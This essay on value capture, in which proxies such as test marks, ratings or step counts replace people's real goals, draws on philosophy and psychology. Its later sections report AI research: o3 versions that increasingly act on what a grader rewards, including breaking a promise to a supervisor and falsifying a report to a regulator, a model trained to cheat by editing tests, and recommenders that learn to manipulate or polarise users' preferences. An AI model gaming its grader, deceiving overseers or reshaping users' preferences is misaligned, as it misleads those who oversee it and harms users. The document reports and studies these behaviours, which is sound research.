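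Some reviewers doubt the comparison with games. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, objects that metrics aren't scoring systems, although people often treat them as if they were. A list of countries by gross domestic product has a winner only once somebody decides that being at the top counts as winning. Martin thinks people can often ignore such lists, but admits that his son can't ignore his school grades, because colleges will take them into account. Nguyen replies to Mounk that people usually have some freedom even when they can't ignore a metric. He has to report his citation counts to administrators, but he can decide how much to care about them.

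In *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, Henderson questions Nguyen's claim that what happens in a game stays separate from the rest of life. A player who lies very well may trouble her friends after the game ends. This objection weakens the contrast between games and institutions, but the argument about badly fitting values doesn't depend on that contrast.

### Coordination and accountability

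Shared metrics let strangers cooperate and let outsiders check what an institution is doing. Mounk argues that standardised tests for university admission are somewhat biased, but less so than personal statements, which wealthy families can hire help with. Nguyen agrees that a crude number can do good. For example, a firm will find it harder to deny being sexist when someone points out that only 5% of its employees are women. He also says that counts of arrests and closed cases exposed corruption in the New York police before officers learned to manipulate them. He admits that he learned this from *The Wire*, a television drama, so it serves more as an illustration than as evidence.

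None of this requires anyone to adopt the metric as a personal value. An official can publish the proportion of women a firm employs, and act on it, without thinking that this is all there is to fairness. Nguyen therefore recommends "value federalism", in which people share standardised goals where large-scale cooperation needs them and keep other values local or personal. Henderson explains that Nguyen prefers this to designing better metrics, which would lead to the same capture again, and to abolishing large institutions, which would be disastrous for people who depend on them. Nguyen is one of those people because he has chronic health problems.

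An unsigned essay, *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, replies that Nguyen hasn't shown more than a loose connection between the scale of a metric and whether it does more good than harm. *The Score* partly answers this by suggesting that large-scale data are most useful for things that are stable across contexts, that people can count mechanically and that involve no value decision, such as the effect of antibiotics on bacteria. This helps identify what institutions can measure well, but it doesn't settle which goals people should share. For example, Nguyen still wants a common target for cutting carbon emissions, even though how far to cut them is partly a value decision.

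Mounk also suggests that prices are an exception to Nguyen's claim that large-scale measures flatten values. A cheap bakery and an expensive one can both survive, because customers who care about different things can each pay for what they want. Nguyen accepts this for croissants, which many people know how to appreciate, but thinks it fails for unusual tastes. He gives the example of his wife's grandfather, who built secret rooms and hidden staircases into his house and planted an elaborate food garden. The developers who bought the house removed all of this because few buyers would have paid for it.

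### Capture as a cure for weakness of will

*The Value of Value Capture* (Ridge, 2021) is the most developed published defence of value capture. It responds to an earlier book by Nguyen, who accepted that turning an activity into a game can help when the goal is simple to begin with, as in learning a language. Ridge argues that capture can also help when the right values are complicated, because it replaces them with cruder ones.

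He imagines someone who enjoys wine with dinner but is at high risk of alcoholism. Ideally, she would drink in moderation. The pleasure of any one drink outweighs its small risk, so drinking seems rational each time. But the risks add up. If each drink had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a disastrous addiction, a thousand drinks would carry a risk of about 63%. She would be safer if she believed that a drink is never worth the risk, even though this is false.

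Ridge concludes that "wrong values" can mean two things. A value may be inaccurate, or it may make its holder's life worse. The belief that a drink is never worth it is wrong only in the first sense. Ridge thinks apps can help people keep this belief, which is hard to do against the evidence. One app, Nomo, tracks to the minute how long it has been since a user's last drink and awards a chip at each milestone.

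Ridge adds that the details matter, since some evidence suggests that people who believe one drink will make them alcoholics again may binge after a single lapse because they assume they have already failed. He also agrees with Nguyen about ordinary fitness tracking, and says that someone who gives up the gym and yoga to reach 10,000 steps is worse off.

Nguyen (2024) doesn't discuss Ridge but grants that capture can help people overcome weakness of will and that the benefits may exceed the costs. This is a fair answer for the Fitbit. Ridge's drinker is a harder case, because reconsidering her value in light of each evening's experience is what puts her in danger. Still, if she adopted the rule because of her own history of binge drinking, she has already fitted it to her circumstances. The case therefore shows that people sometimes do better to stop adjusting a value, but it gives less support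 to adopting one that an institution designed for everybody.

The unsigned essay makes the simpler point that a Fitbit owner may do her reflecting when she decides to buy the device, much as someone might decide once to eat the same breakfast every day. According to the essay, this is harmless if she adopted the metric willingly and sometimes checks that her reasons still hold. Nguyen does not object to someone who makes those checks and would act on them, because she is using a controlled proxy. He worries that people stop checking. He has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

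### When the crude value is an improvement

Nguyen's first condition assumes that the captured person has rich values or is developing them, which isn't true of everyone. As a young man, Nguyen thought exercise was a dull way to burn calories. The difficulty scale in climbing gave him a reason to learn to control his body, and he discovered through this that movement could be beautiful. He tells Mounk that clear scoring systems make good starting points because a newcomer can't yet see what is valuable about an activity. The scale helped him for about five years and began to spoil climbing for him only when he stopped improving.

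A crude metric may also be better than a bad settled value. A department whose members have always hired their friends might become fairer if they cared only about a diversity target. The argument about fit doesn't rule this out, since it compares a metric with the values people would reach by careful adjustment, not with the values they happen to have.

The unsigned essay argues that Nguyen understates his case by worrying about crude values but not about maximising. It cites the philosopher Susan Wolf's argument that a person who devoted every hour to doing good would have no time for novels or the oboe, and would be poor company. By the same reasoning, even a metric that captured everything someone cared about might do harm if she maximised it. This may be true of some people, but John and Shelley weren't maximising anything. They cancelled dinners because they had not reached a fixed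 daily target. Even a modest goal can therefore displace other values if it always takes priority.

### How common capture is

Nguyen says value capture is quite common and well documented in research. The studies he cites show that rankings and indicators change what people attend to and how institutions behave. They are much less clear about how many people would keep following a metric if it stopped bringing rewards and plainly served their other values badly. The story of John and Shelley is second-hand, and Nguyen is only guessing at what they were thinking.

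Personal accounts also give evidence both for and against value capture. Martin recalls racing through the easiest lessons on the language app Duolingo just before midnight to extend his streak of consecutive days, while learning very little. Nguyen's earlier book had treated Duolingo as a fairly safe case, because learning a language is a clear goal. Henderson lost a lot of weight and found that he cared less about the number on the scale than about being able to play with his son for longer. He did start tracking his blood pressure, because high blood pressure runs in his family and he doesn't want to die of a heart attack in his fifties.

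## How to tell whether a proxy has replaced the goal

Martin could report that his Duolingo streak was teaching him very little, but someone watching him keep it up could only have guessed whether he thought the lessons were working or had stopped caring about the language.

A hypothetical teacher wants her pupils to be able to solve unfamiliar kinds of maths problem. Her district judges her by their marks in a multiple-choice test each June. Since Easter she has spent most lessons drilling past papers. Her pupils now recognise the usual questions but can't explain the answers.

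### Four explanations for the same lessons

She may still want understanding but mistakenly believe that marks rise only when understanding does. She would then take better marks as a sign that understanding has improved.

Or she may be complying with incentives. She knows that pupils learn little from past papers, but poor results would cost her a bonus or bring in an inspector.

In application capture, she would sincerely say that she teaches for understanding, but she would let the marks decide whether a lesson had worked.

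In full replacement, which Nguyen calls wholesale capture, she wants high marks for their own sake and would describe her aims that way.

Mistaken belief and application capture are the hardest to tell apart, and the term surrogation is loose enough to cover both. They differ in how the teacher treats evidence. If she is mistaken, she will worry when nobody in the class can solve an unfamiliar problem one afternoon. If the marks have captured her judgement, she may blame tiredness, because the class did well in last week's practice test.

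The table shows how she would respond to several tests in each state.

| Test | Mistaken belief | Compliance | Application capture | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: she must choose between marks and understanding | Chooses understanding once she sees the conflict | Chooses marks while they pay | Chooses marks and counts them as understanding | Chooses marks |
| Disclosure: she learns that marks no longer track understanding | Changes her lessons | Changes nothing, because she knew | Agrees, but goes on judging lessons by marks | Changes nothing, because she wants the marks |
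| Revision: does she check marks against understanding? | Yes, if something prompts her | Yes, but she can't act on the answer | Only by looking at other marks | No |
| Removal of the reward | Keeps drilling | Stops drilling | Keeps drilling | Keeps drilling |
| Removal of the test as well | Keeps drilling, because she thinks it teaches | Stops drilling | Looks for another score to judge by | Looks for another score to raise |
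| Self-report | "I want them to understand" | Admits in private that the test is poor | "I want them to understand" | "I want high marks" |

Experimenters have used the conflict and removal tests. The revision test and the warning about self-report come from Nguyen's account of value capture. The disclosure test is inferred from what a mistaken belief is, and the table's predictions are inferred from the definitions of the four states. Real teachers will often be in more than one state at once.

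### Conflict and disclosure

All four states produce the same lessons as long as marks and understanding rise together. To tell them apart, an observer has to find or create a situation where the teacher must choose between marks and understanding. Suppose the teacher gets an extra hour a week. She can use it to teach tricks for ruling out wrong options, which would raise marks, or to work on unfamiliar problems, which wouldn't. Bentley's chess experiment was similar, because he could compare equally lopsided games that differed in material.

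A teacher's choice between an hour on tricks that raise marks and an hour on understanding shows what she values only if she knows what each would achieve. Otherwise, she may just be mistaken about teaching. She must also face no penalty for choosing understanding, or a teacher who uses the tricks only to comply will look the same as one who values marks. Even then, one choice doesn't reveal much. She might accept the tricks for a gain of ten marks a pupil and refuse them for a gain of one, which would suggest that she cares about both marks and understanding. Varying the size of the gain would show how much understanding she is willing to give up for a mark.

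Nguyen's descriptions of captured people are informal conflict tests. He mentions people who keep up their step counts even though it hurts their knees, and academics who try to publish in highly ranked journals even though the work bores them. These signs suggest capture but don't prove it, since an academic without a permanent job may have good reasons to put up with boredom.

For the disclosure test, the head could give the class the same questions without the multiple-choice options and show the teacher the poor results. If the teacher then changes her lessons, she had a mistaken belief. If she doesn't, her response is harder to interpret, because she may think the class had a bad day, know no other way to teach the topic, or be afraid of the inspector.

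What the teacher learns also matters. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that merely uncovering the roots of a phobia or compulsion doesn't end it. He cites a writer who could explain why a locomotive had once frightened him but not why he was still afraid. Similarly, a teacher might learn that she cares about marks because her first head teacher praised her for them, and still care about them. Her continuing to care wouldn't tell us whether she thinks marks track understanding.

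Psychologists who study habits use a related method. They make a reward worthless, or stop an action from producing it, and see whether people carry on. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to use extensive training to produce habits that persist despite such changes, including two attempts to replicate the original demonstration. Either such habits are hard to create in a laboratory or these tests are poor at detecting them. A teacher's years of drilling are therefore weak evidence that she could no longer respond to bad news about the test.

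### Revision and removal

An observer can use the revision test to find out whether the marks are still a controlled proxy, meaning one that the teacher checks against understanding. The observer could look for times when she dropped a type of exercise because her pupils weren't learning from it, even though it raised their marks.

Finding no such occasion proves little if the marks have served her well so far, since a careful user has no reason to abandon a proxy that works. The informative cases are those where understanding has visibly suffered. Even then, a teacher may think poorly of the test but keep drilling because the decision isn't hers. The observer therefore has to ask separately what she thinks of the marks and what she is free to do about them.

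Removal can mean taking away the bonus while the test continues, or abolishing the test too. If the drilling stops when the bonus does, compliance is the likely explanation. If it continues, compliance becomes less likely, but the other three states all remain possible. The observer may also have overlooked other rewards, such as a teacher's reputation for good results, which may last for years after the school cancels the bonus.

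Habit complicates the removal test further. Allport cites industrial research in which workers sped up in response to special incentives and kept the faster pace after those ended. He counts this as evidence that a means can become a motive in its own right. But the workers may have just got used to the pace, and he himself calls it a habit. According to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863), people can go on doing from habit what they no longer desire.

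One way to tell habit from desire would be to change how the teacher can get high marks, though this is an inference and not an established test. Suppose the district replaces multiple choice with short written answers, which makes her old drills useless, and pays no bonus. If she drilled out of habit, she has no particular reason to look for new tricks. If she wants high marks for their own sake, she will probably learn what earns them in the new format.

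### What people say about their own aims

Asking the teacher takes little effort and can identify two of the states. A compliant teacher may say in confidence that the test is a nuisance, and in full replacement a teacher may say openly that she wants the best marks in the district. But in application capture she would give the same sincere answer as a teacher with a mistaken belief. It would be more revealing to ask about particular cases, such as which of last month's lessons went well and how she could tell.

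Inner conflict is also an unreliable sign that a proxy has replaced the goal. Nguyen points out that a captured person may be energetic, wholehearted and fully identified with the work. If anything, a teacher who dreads the test and resents the past papers is more likely to be complying with the proxy than to have adopted it as the goal.

People also say what they think the questioner wants to hear. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a programme that gave Kenyan primary school teachers prizes for exam results. Of the teachers surveyed, 75% said the programme had led them to set more homework, but their pupils reported getting no more homework than pupils in the comparison schools.

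### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

This programme also shows how far the other tests can be applied to real teachers. A Dutch charity offered it to 50 schools, chosen at random from 100. In 1998 and 1999, every upper-grade teacher in a winning school received a prize, such as a suit or a tea set, worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. The prize formula used district exam results and gave very low scores to pupils who didn't sit the exams. The charity also set its own exams, which didn't affect the prizes.

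By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the comparison schools. Glewwe and colleagues calculate that about two thirds of this gain came from more enrolled pupils sitting the exams. The dropout rate didn't change. Scores among those who took the district exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, while the effect on the charity's exams, which by then mostly required written answers, was close to zero. Teachers were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time, but their schools held more exam preparation sessions.

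In the year after the prizes ended, the difference on the formula was only 0.03 standard deviations and not statistically significant. This suggests compliance, because teachers who had come to believe that exam preparation was the best way to teach, or to want high scores for themselves, would have had reason to keep up the effort.

The estimates are so imprecise that the difference between the gains on the two kinds of exam isn't statistically significant. A small gain on the district exams may have outlasted the prizes. All these figures are averages, so a few teachers' aims could have changed without affecting them much. And two years of prizes may be too short a time for capture, which Nguyen describes as happening over a career.

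Holloway and Brass (2018), in *Making accountable teachers*, compared two groups of American teachers nearly a decade apart. The first group worked under No Child Left Behind, a 2001 law that held schools to account for test results, and saw its demands as outside intrusions. The second group worked when states were beginning to rate individual teachers by estimates of how much they had added to their pupils' scores. These teachers understood themselves and their quality through such measures.

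This looks like a move from compliance to application capture, but the two qualitative studies involved different teachers under different policies. The later group may have picked up the official vocabulary without changing how they judged a lesson. Finding out would have required giving the same teachers a conflict test or a removal test.

### Goals that are unformed, defined by the measure or temporary

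The tests assume there is a goal to compare with the proxy, but a newly qualified teacher may not yet have worked out what she thinks good teaching is. An observer could instead ask whether anything besides marks, such as a pupil's strange question or her own boredom, ever changes her idea of a good lesson. This extends Nguyen's point that people need such feedback to develop values that suit them. If only marks ever change her idea of a good lesson, they have probably kept her from forming a goal.

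A measure can also help create what it measures. In Kenya, results in the national leaving exam determine which secondary school, if any, will take a pupil. A pupil who learns to guess well may win a place without knowing any more mathematics, though Glewwe and colleagues note that other pupils lose out as a result. A teacher who drills past papers may therefore be putting her pupils' prospects first, and a check that compares marks only with understanding would misclassify her as pursuing marks for their own sake.

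The ratings that Holloway and Brass discuss raise a similar problem. If a profession comes to use "good teacher" partly to mean a teacher with a high rating, the ratings will be at least partly correct by definition. An observer then has to check some part of the goal that the ratings don't define, such as whether pupils can solve a new kind of problem.

It also matters when someone's choices are observed. Suppose the teacher bets a colleague that her class will gain more marks by June. For two months she pursues marks single-mindedly and enjoys it, as players do with the goal of a game. Her choices in May might look like full replacement. Better evidence would be whether she returns to unfamiliar problems in July, and whether she would have called off the bet if a pupil had become ill with worry.

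### Means that people come to want for themselves

Sometimes a means becomes an end, and the person is glad of it. Mill says that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet people come to want money for itself, and their desire to own it can keep growing while their desire for what it buys declines. In a removal test, a miser would keep hoarding money after losing interest in everything it could buy.

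Mill thinks people come to love virtue by the same process. They first value it because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and later for its own sake, even when it does no good. He says utilitarians should encourage this love of virtue as strongly as possible. A conflict test would give the same result for the miser and the virtuous person, because each sticks to the former means when it no longer serves the original end. Mill distinguishes them by their effects on other people, which the test doesn't measure.

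Mill also thinks that in such cases money has become part of the person's happiness, along with music or health, rather than displacing it. In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore objected that this contradicts Mill's claim that people desire only pleasure. The objection matters for Mill's proof that happiness is the only end, but it matters less for telling whether a proxy has replaced a goal, because both philosophers accept that some people want money for itself. A teacher who comes to enjoy high marks has gained a goal if she still cares about understanding as much as before. The marks have begun to replace understanding only if she cares less about it.

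Allport thought such changes were normal in adults. He used the term functional autonomy for a motive that no longer depends on the motives it grew out of. His examples are a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker, and a student who takes a course because it is compulsory and stays absorbed in the subject for life. If he is right, we can't infer what the teacher wants now from how her interest in marks began. She may have started chasing them for the bonus and since come to love them, or the bonus may still be her only reason.

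The psychologist William McDougall, who traced motives to instincts, had objected that if habits could become motives, then walking and dressing should motivate people more strongly the better they got at them. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only until they have mastered it. A learner is eager to master driving, but an experienced driver only wants to get somewhere. He thought art, science and love continue to motivate people because nobody ever finishes with them. On this view, a score that can always go higher should hold people's interest better than one with a maximum they can reach, though Allport didn't apply his theory to metrics.

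His example of a mother shows why we can't treat every replacement as a loss. At first she looks after her child out of fear of the law and the neighbours, but she comes to love the child so much that she stays devoted even when the child becomes a disgrace to her. If she learned how her love began, she would presumably still want to keep it, whereas a miser might wish he could stop loving money. These wishes are meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have.

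Asking people whether they endorse a change in what they value can separate some welcome replacements from unwelcome ones. But a teacher who has come to care only about marks may endorse that change because she now judges it by marks. Her approval shows that she has no inner conflict about the change, but not whether it was good.

### A conflict test for an AI model

The conflict test is easier to run on a language model than on a teacher, because researchers can make copies of the model and teach each copy something different. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This score is a proxy for what the developers want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour,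 a model that follows the developers' intentions acts just like one that follows the grader.

Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking for a model's tendency to act on what it believes the grader rewards. When the prompt stated the grader's preferences, models sometimes recognised this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore trained the models further on invented news articles, memos and textbooks that treated the preferences as established facts. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that the models couldn't copy an example.

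A model taught only about the grader might adopt the grader's preferred style because it infers that users want whatever the grader rewards. Two copies of the model therefore learned that the grader and users prefer opposite styles, with the preferences swapped between the copies. Suppose one copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs when the grader prefers them and users prefer double ones, and the other uses them in 30% when the preferences are swapped. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative if users had more influence than the grader.

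The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers used three neutral coding styles and four parties, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each combination of two parties, a style and a direction needed its own copy of the model, so there were 36 copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer tasks.

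The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
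|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before the extra training as after learning the grader rewarded finishing. So most of the gap came from copies that became honest when they learned the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator.

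To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but in its results on three of the four sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned that way. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

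The main result comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The extra training may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. They had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model could just mean that the documents hadn't had their intended effect on it. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they are less likely to explain the increase between versions, because every version learned from the same documents.

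The model's written reasoning, like the teacher's self-report, is an incomplete guide to behaviour. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%.

The study doesn't determine whether the grader's approval has become an end for the model. A model might pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that aim. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The same ambiguity exists between full replacement and compliance in the teacher. A removal test might help to resolve it. Researchers could teach some copies of the model that nobody will grade or retrain them again, then see whether they still act on past graders' preferences. This would work only if the copies believed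 it, and Højmark and colleagues aren't sure that more capable models will keep believing such documents.

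## Why a system that maximises satisfaction can gain by changing preferences

The same answer gets the same mark on the district's maths test, however the teacher has spent the year. But a viewer may rate the same video differently because the videos she has already watched have changed what she enjoys. A service that measures its success by ratings can therefore raise them by finding videos that suit her better, or by changing her preferences so that she is easier to please.

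Suppose the video service asks viewers to rate each evening out of 10, and its software maximises the total. One viewer gives an evening of documentaries a 7 and an evening of serials a 4. Five evenings of serials would change her tastes, and she would give each later one a 9. Compared with showing documentaries, the software would lose 15 points over the first five evenings and gain 2 on each later evening, so changing her tastes raises the total if the software plans at least 13 evenings ahead. Over 30 evenings, the total is 210 points with documentaries and 245 with serials.

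The software can find this without any concept of taste, by trying both sequences on enough viewers and keeping the one with the higher total.

### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse systems that can change people's preferences. They modify the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step, in which one fixed reward function scores everything the system does. In their version, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which the system's actions can change.

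Let *R*(*a*; θ) be the reward that a person in state θ gives to action *a*. The system takes actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, while the person passes through states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂. (The full model also tracks the outside world.) People in different states may score the same action differently, so the designer has to decide whose scores to add up. Two of the options are:

- the real-time objective, *R*(*a*₀; θ₀) + *R*(*a*₁; θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂; θ₂) + …
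- the initial-self objective, *R*(*a*₀; θ₀) + *R*(*a*₁; θ₀) + *R*(*a*₂; θ₀) + …

The real-time objective evaluates each action by the preferences the person has when the system takes it, while the initial-self objective always uses the preferences the person started with, even long after they have changed.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time optimise something close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. When developers learn a user's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them, the system's objective is closer to the initial-self objective.

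The cognitive state θ includes beliefs, emotions and passing urges as well as preferences, so a change in θ isn't necessarily a change in what someone values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants an assistant to bring it, and a method that learns rewards from behaviour might record this as a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases, but they doubt that any method can fully separate preferences from everything else that affects people's choices.

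### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, and would give the system a score of −100 for showing him one and 10 for leaving him alone. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 for each further exposure and −100 for being left alone. If the system stops, he returns to his original preferences.

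Under the real-time objective, the original Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and the converted Bob scores each later one at 100. Over *H* steps, constant exposure therefore gives a total of 100(*H* − 2), compared with 10*H* for doing nothing.

| Steps (*H*) | Constant exposure | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert Bob, even though the only Bob who exists when it starts objects strongly.

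Carroll and colleagues argue that justifying this result by weighing the converted Bob's satisfaction against the original Bob's displeasure assumes we can compare scores from different selves and add them together. In another of their examples, a person initially gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, but once influenced gives 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the system did nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, but influencing the person nine times and stopping at the last step earns 185, because the influenced self gives higher scores for everything. A service that relied on star ratings could in principle make the same kind of gain by making its viewers more generous.

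Bob can't protect himself by exaggerating his objections either. If his original self objected more strongly to longer plans, his converted self could raise its marks in response, and this escalation could continue without end.

We can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired but wants them once she is energised. Many people who would object to what happens to Bob would accept what happens to Diana, so although the model shows when a system is rewarded for changing someone, we have to judge separately whether the change is wrong.

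Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where the change is permanent and nothing happens by chance. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system with the real-time objective will make the change once it plans far enough ahead, because the higher average eventually outweighs any initial loss of reward.

### What the initial-self objective locks in

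The initial-self objective scores every exposure by the original Bob's preferences, including exposures his converted self would enjoy. Constant exposure then scores −100*H* and doing nothing still scores 10*H*, so the system does nothing.

The result is less attractive if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. Constant exposure scores 100*H* and doing nothing scores −100*H*, so the system keeps showing him theories. If he lost interest anyway, the system would try to convert him again, because his new wishes don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob what he wants might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will still say he wants conspiracy theories.

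They suggest that a therapy chatbot could have the same problem. If a client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns past the point when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

The initial-self objective doesn't remove every reason to change people, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. His starting self scores being a poet highly, so the system persuades him to become one. He then hates it and would score each further step −10, but the objective counts only his original scores. The system has changed what he wants as a side effect of giving him the life his old self wanted.

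### Whether training finds the strategy

Software may not learn to influence users even when a calculation shows that doing so would increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. For each user, their recommender picked 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. One user, labelled "strong left", began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

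Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that an article from the opposing side tends to make partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. In the simulation, the system at first loses about 0.3 of a click when it shows the strong left user a right-wing article. But enough of these articles can add 0.35 of a click to every later left-wing recommendation.

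The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings in the long run. With left-wing users, it learned to spend most of the first quarter of the sequence finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to polarise centrists, whose preferences couldn't change in this simulation.

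A much simpler recommender earned a similar total reward by choosing at random for the first ten articles and then keeping to the source with the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. The similar totals also suggest that deliberate polarisation brought little extra reward in this setting. But choosing at random polarises some users by accident, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of deliberate polarisation.

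Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that considered only immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. We can picture their users' preferences as compass directions, all starting near 130 degrees. Under a model from economics, these preferences drifted towards ones the users expected the recommender to satisfy more easily. Users also chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there.

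The table shows the value of what each recommender's users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The last column uses the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
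| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by users' current preferences and worst by the other two standards. It had moved most users' preferences to one region of the compass and then satisfied those new preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but not as far.

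The researchers then trained a long-horizon recommender to do well by all three standards at once, which penalised it for moving users' current preferences away from the other two sets. Engagement judged by current preferences fell by about 30%, and the other two scores rose sharply. Some improvement was inevitable, because the recommender was now trained on those scores. The method still worked when the researchers estimated users' preferences from their past choices instead of reading them from the simulation, which is a more useful finding because a real service would have only the choices.

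Starting preferences alone would be a poor standard, for the same reason they worked badly for Bob. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord. A service that relied on an old model of her tastes would keep showing her very little political content.

The researchers designed both sets of simulations so that recommendations could change users' preferences and the system could gain by changing them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training can lead a system to exploit such an opportunity, but only field studies can show whether real users' preferences change in these ways.

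### Systems that look only a short way ahead

Recommenders have traditionally optimised for users' immediate response, although companies including YouTube and Meta had begun to work on longer horizons by 2022. A system that optimises only for the next click seems to gain nothing by changing anyone's preferences. Bob's case partly supports this objection, because a system that plans only one or two steps ahead scores higher by leaving him alone. A short horizon rules out strategies that take too long to carry out, and strategies that lower the score at first by more than they can raise it in the time available.

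But a system with a short horizon also overlooks delayed harm. Another example in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper is clickbait, which gets a click now but later leaves the user disillusioned with the service. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, whereas one that looks further can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to encourage compulsive use, which takes time to develop. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where influence is the best strategy whenever the horizon is an odd number of steps, but never when it is even, so a shorter horizon is not always safer.

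It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the viewer to keep watching during that session. Such software makes one choice at a time, but its prediction covers everything that follows in the session, including any effect on the viewer. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on new data, it learns more about the results of its own choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining leads to the same strategy as explicit long-range planning under idealised conditions, which include accurate predictions and viewers whose behaviour follows stable patterns. Real services only partly meet these conditions, and nobody has measured how much difference that makes.

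The procedure for choosing among systems can also favour those that act as if they plan ahead, even when none of them does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a simple game where learners could defect or cooperate. Defecting always earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next step's reward by a whole point, so cooperating stood for any action that gives up some reward now to improve the situation later. The learners adjusted their behaviour to immediate reward alone, and when they trained separately they learned to defect, as the researchers intended.

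The researchers then added an outer loop, which repeatedly replaced the worst-performing learners in a group with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners now often cooperated. They still took no account of future reward, but the loop favoured those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

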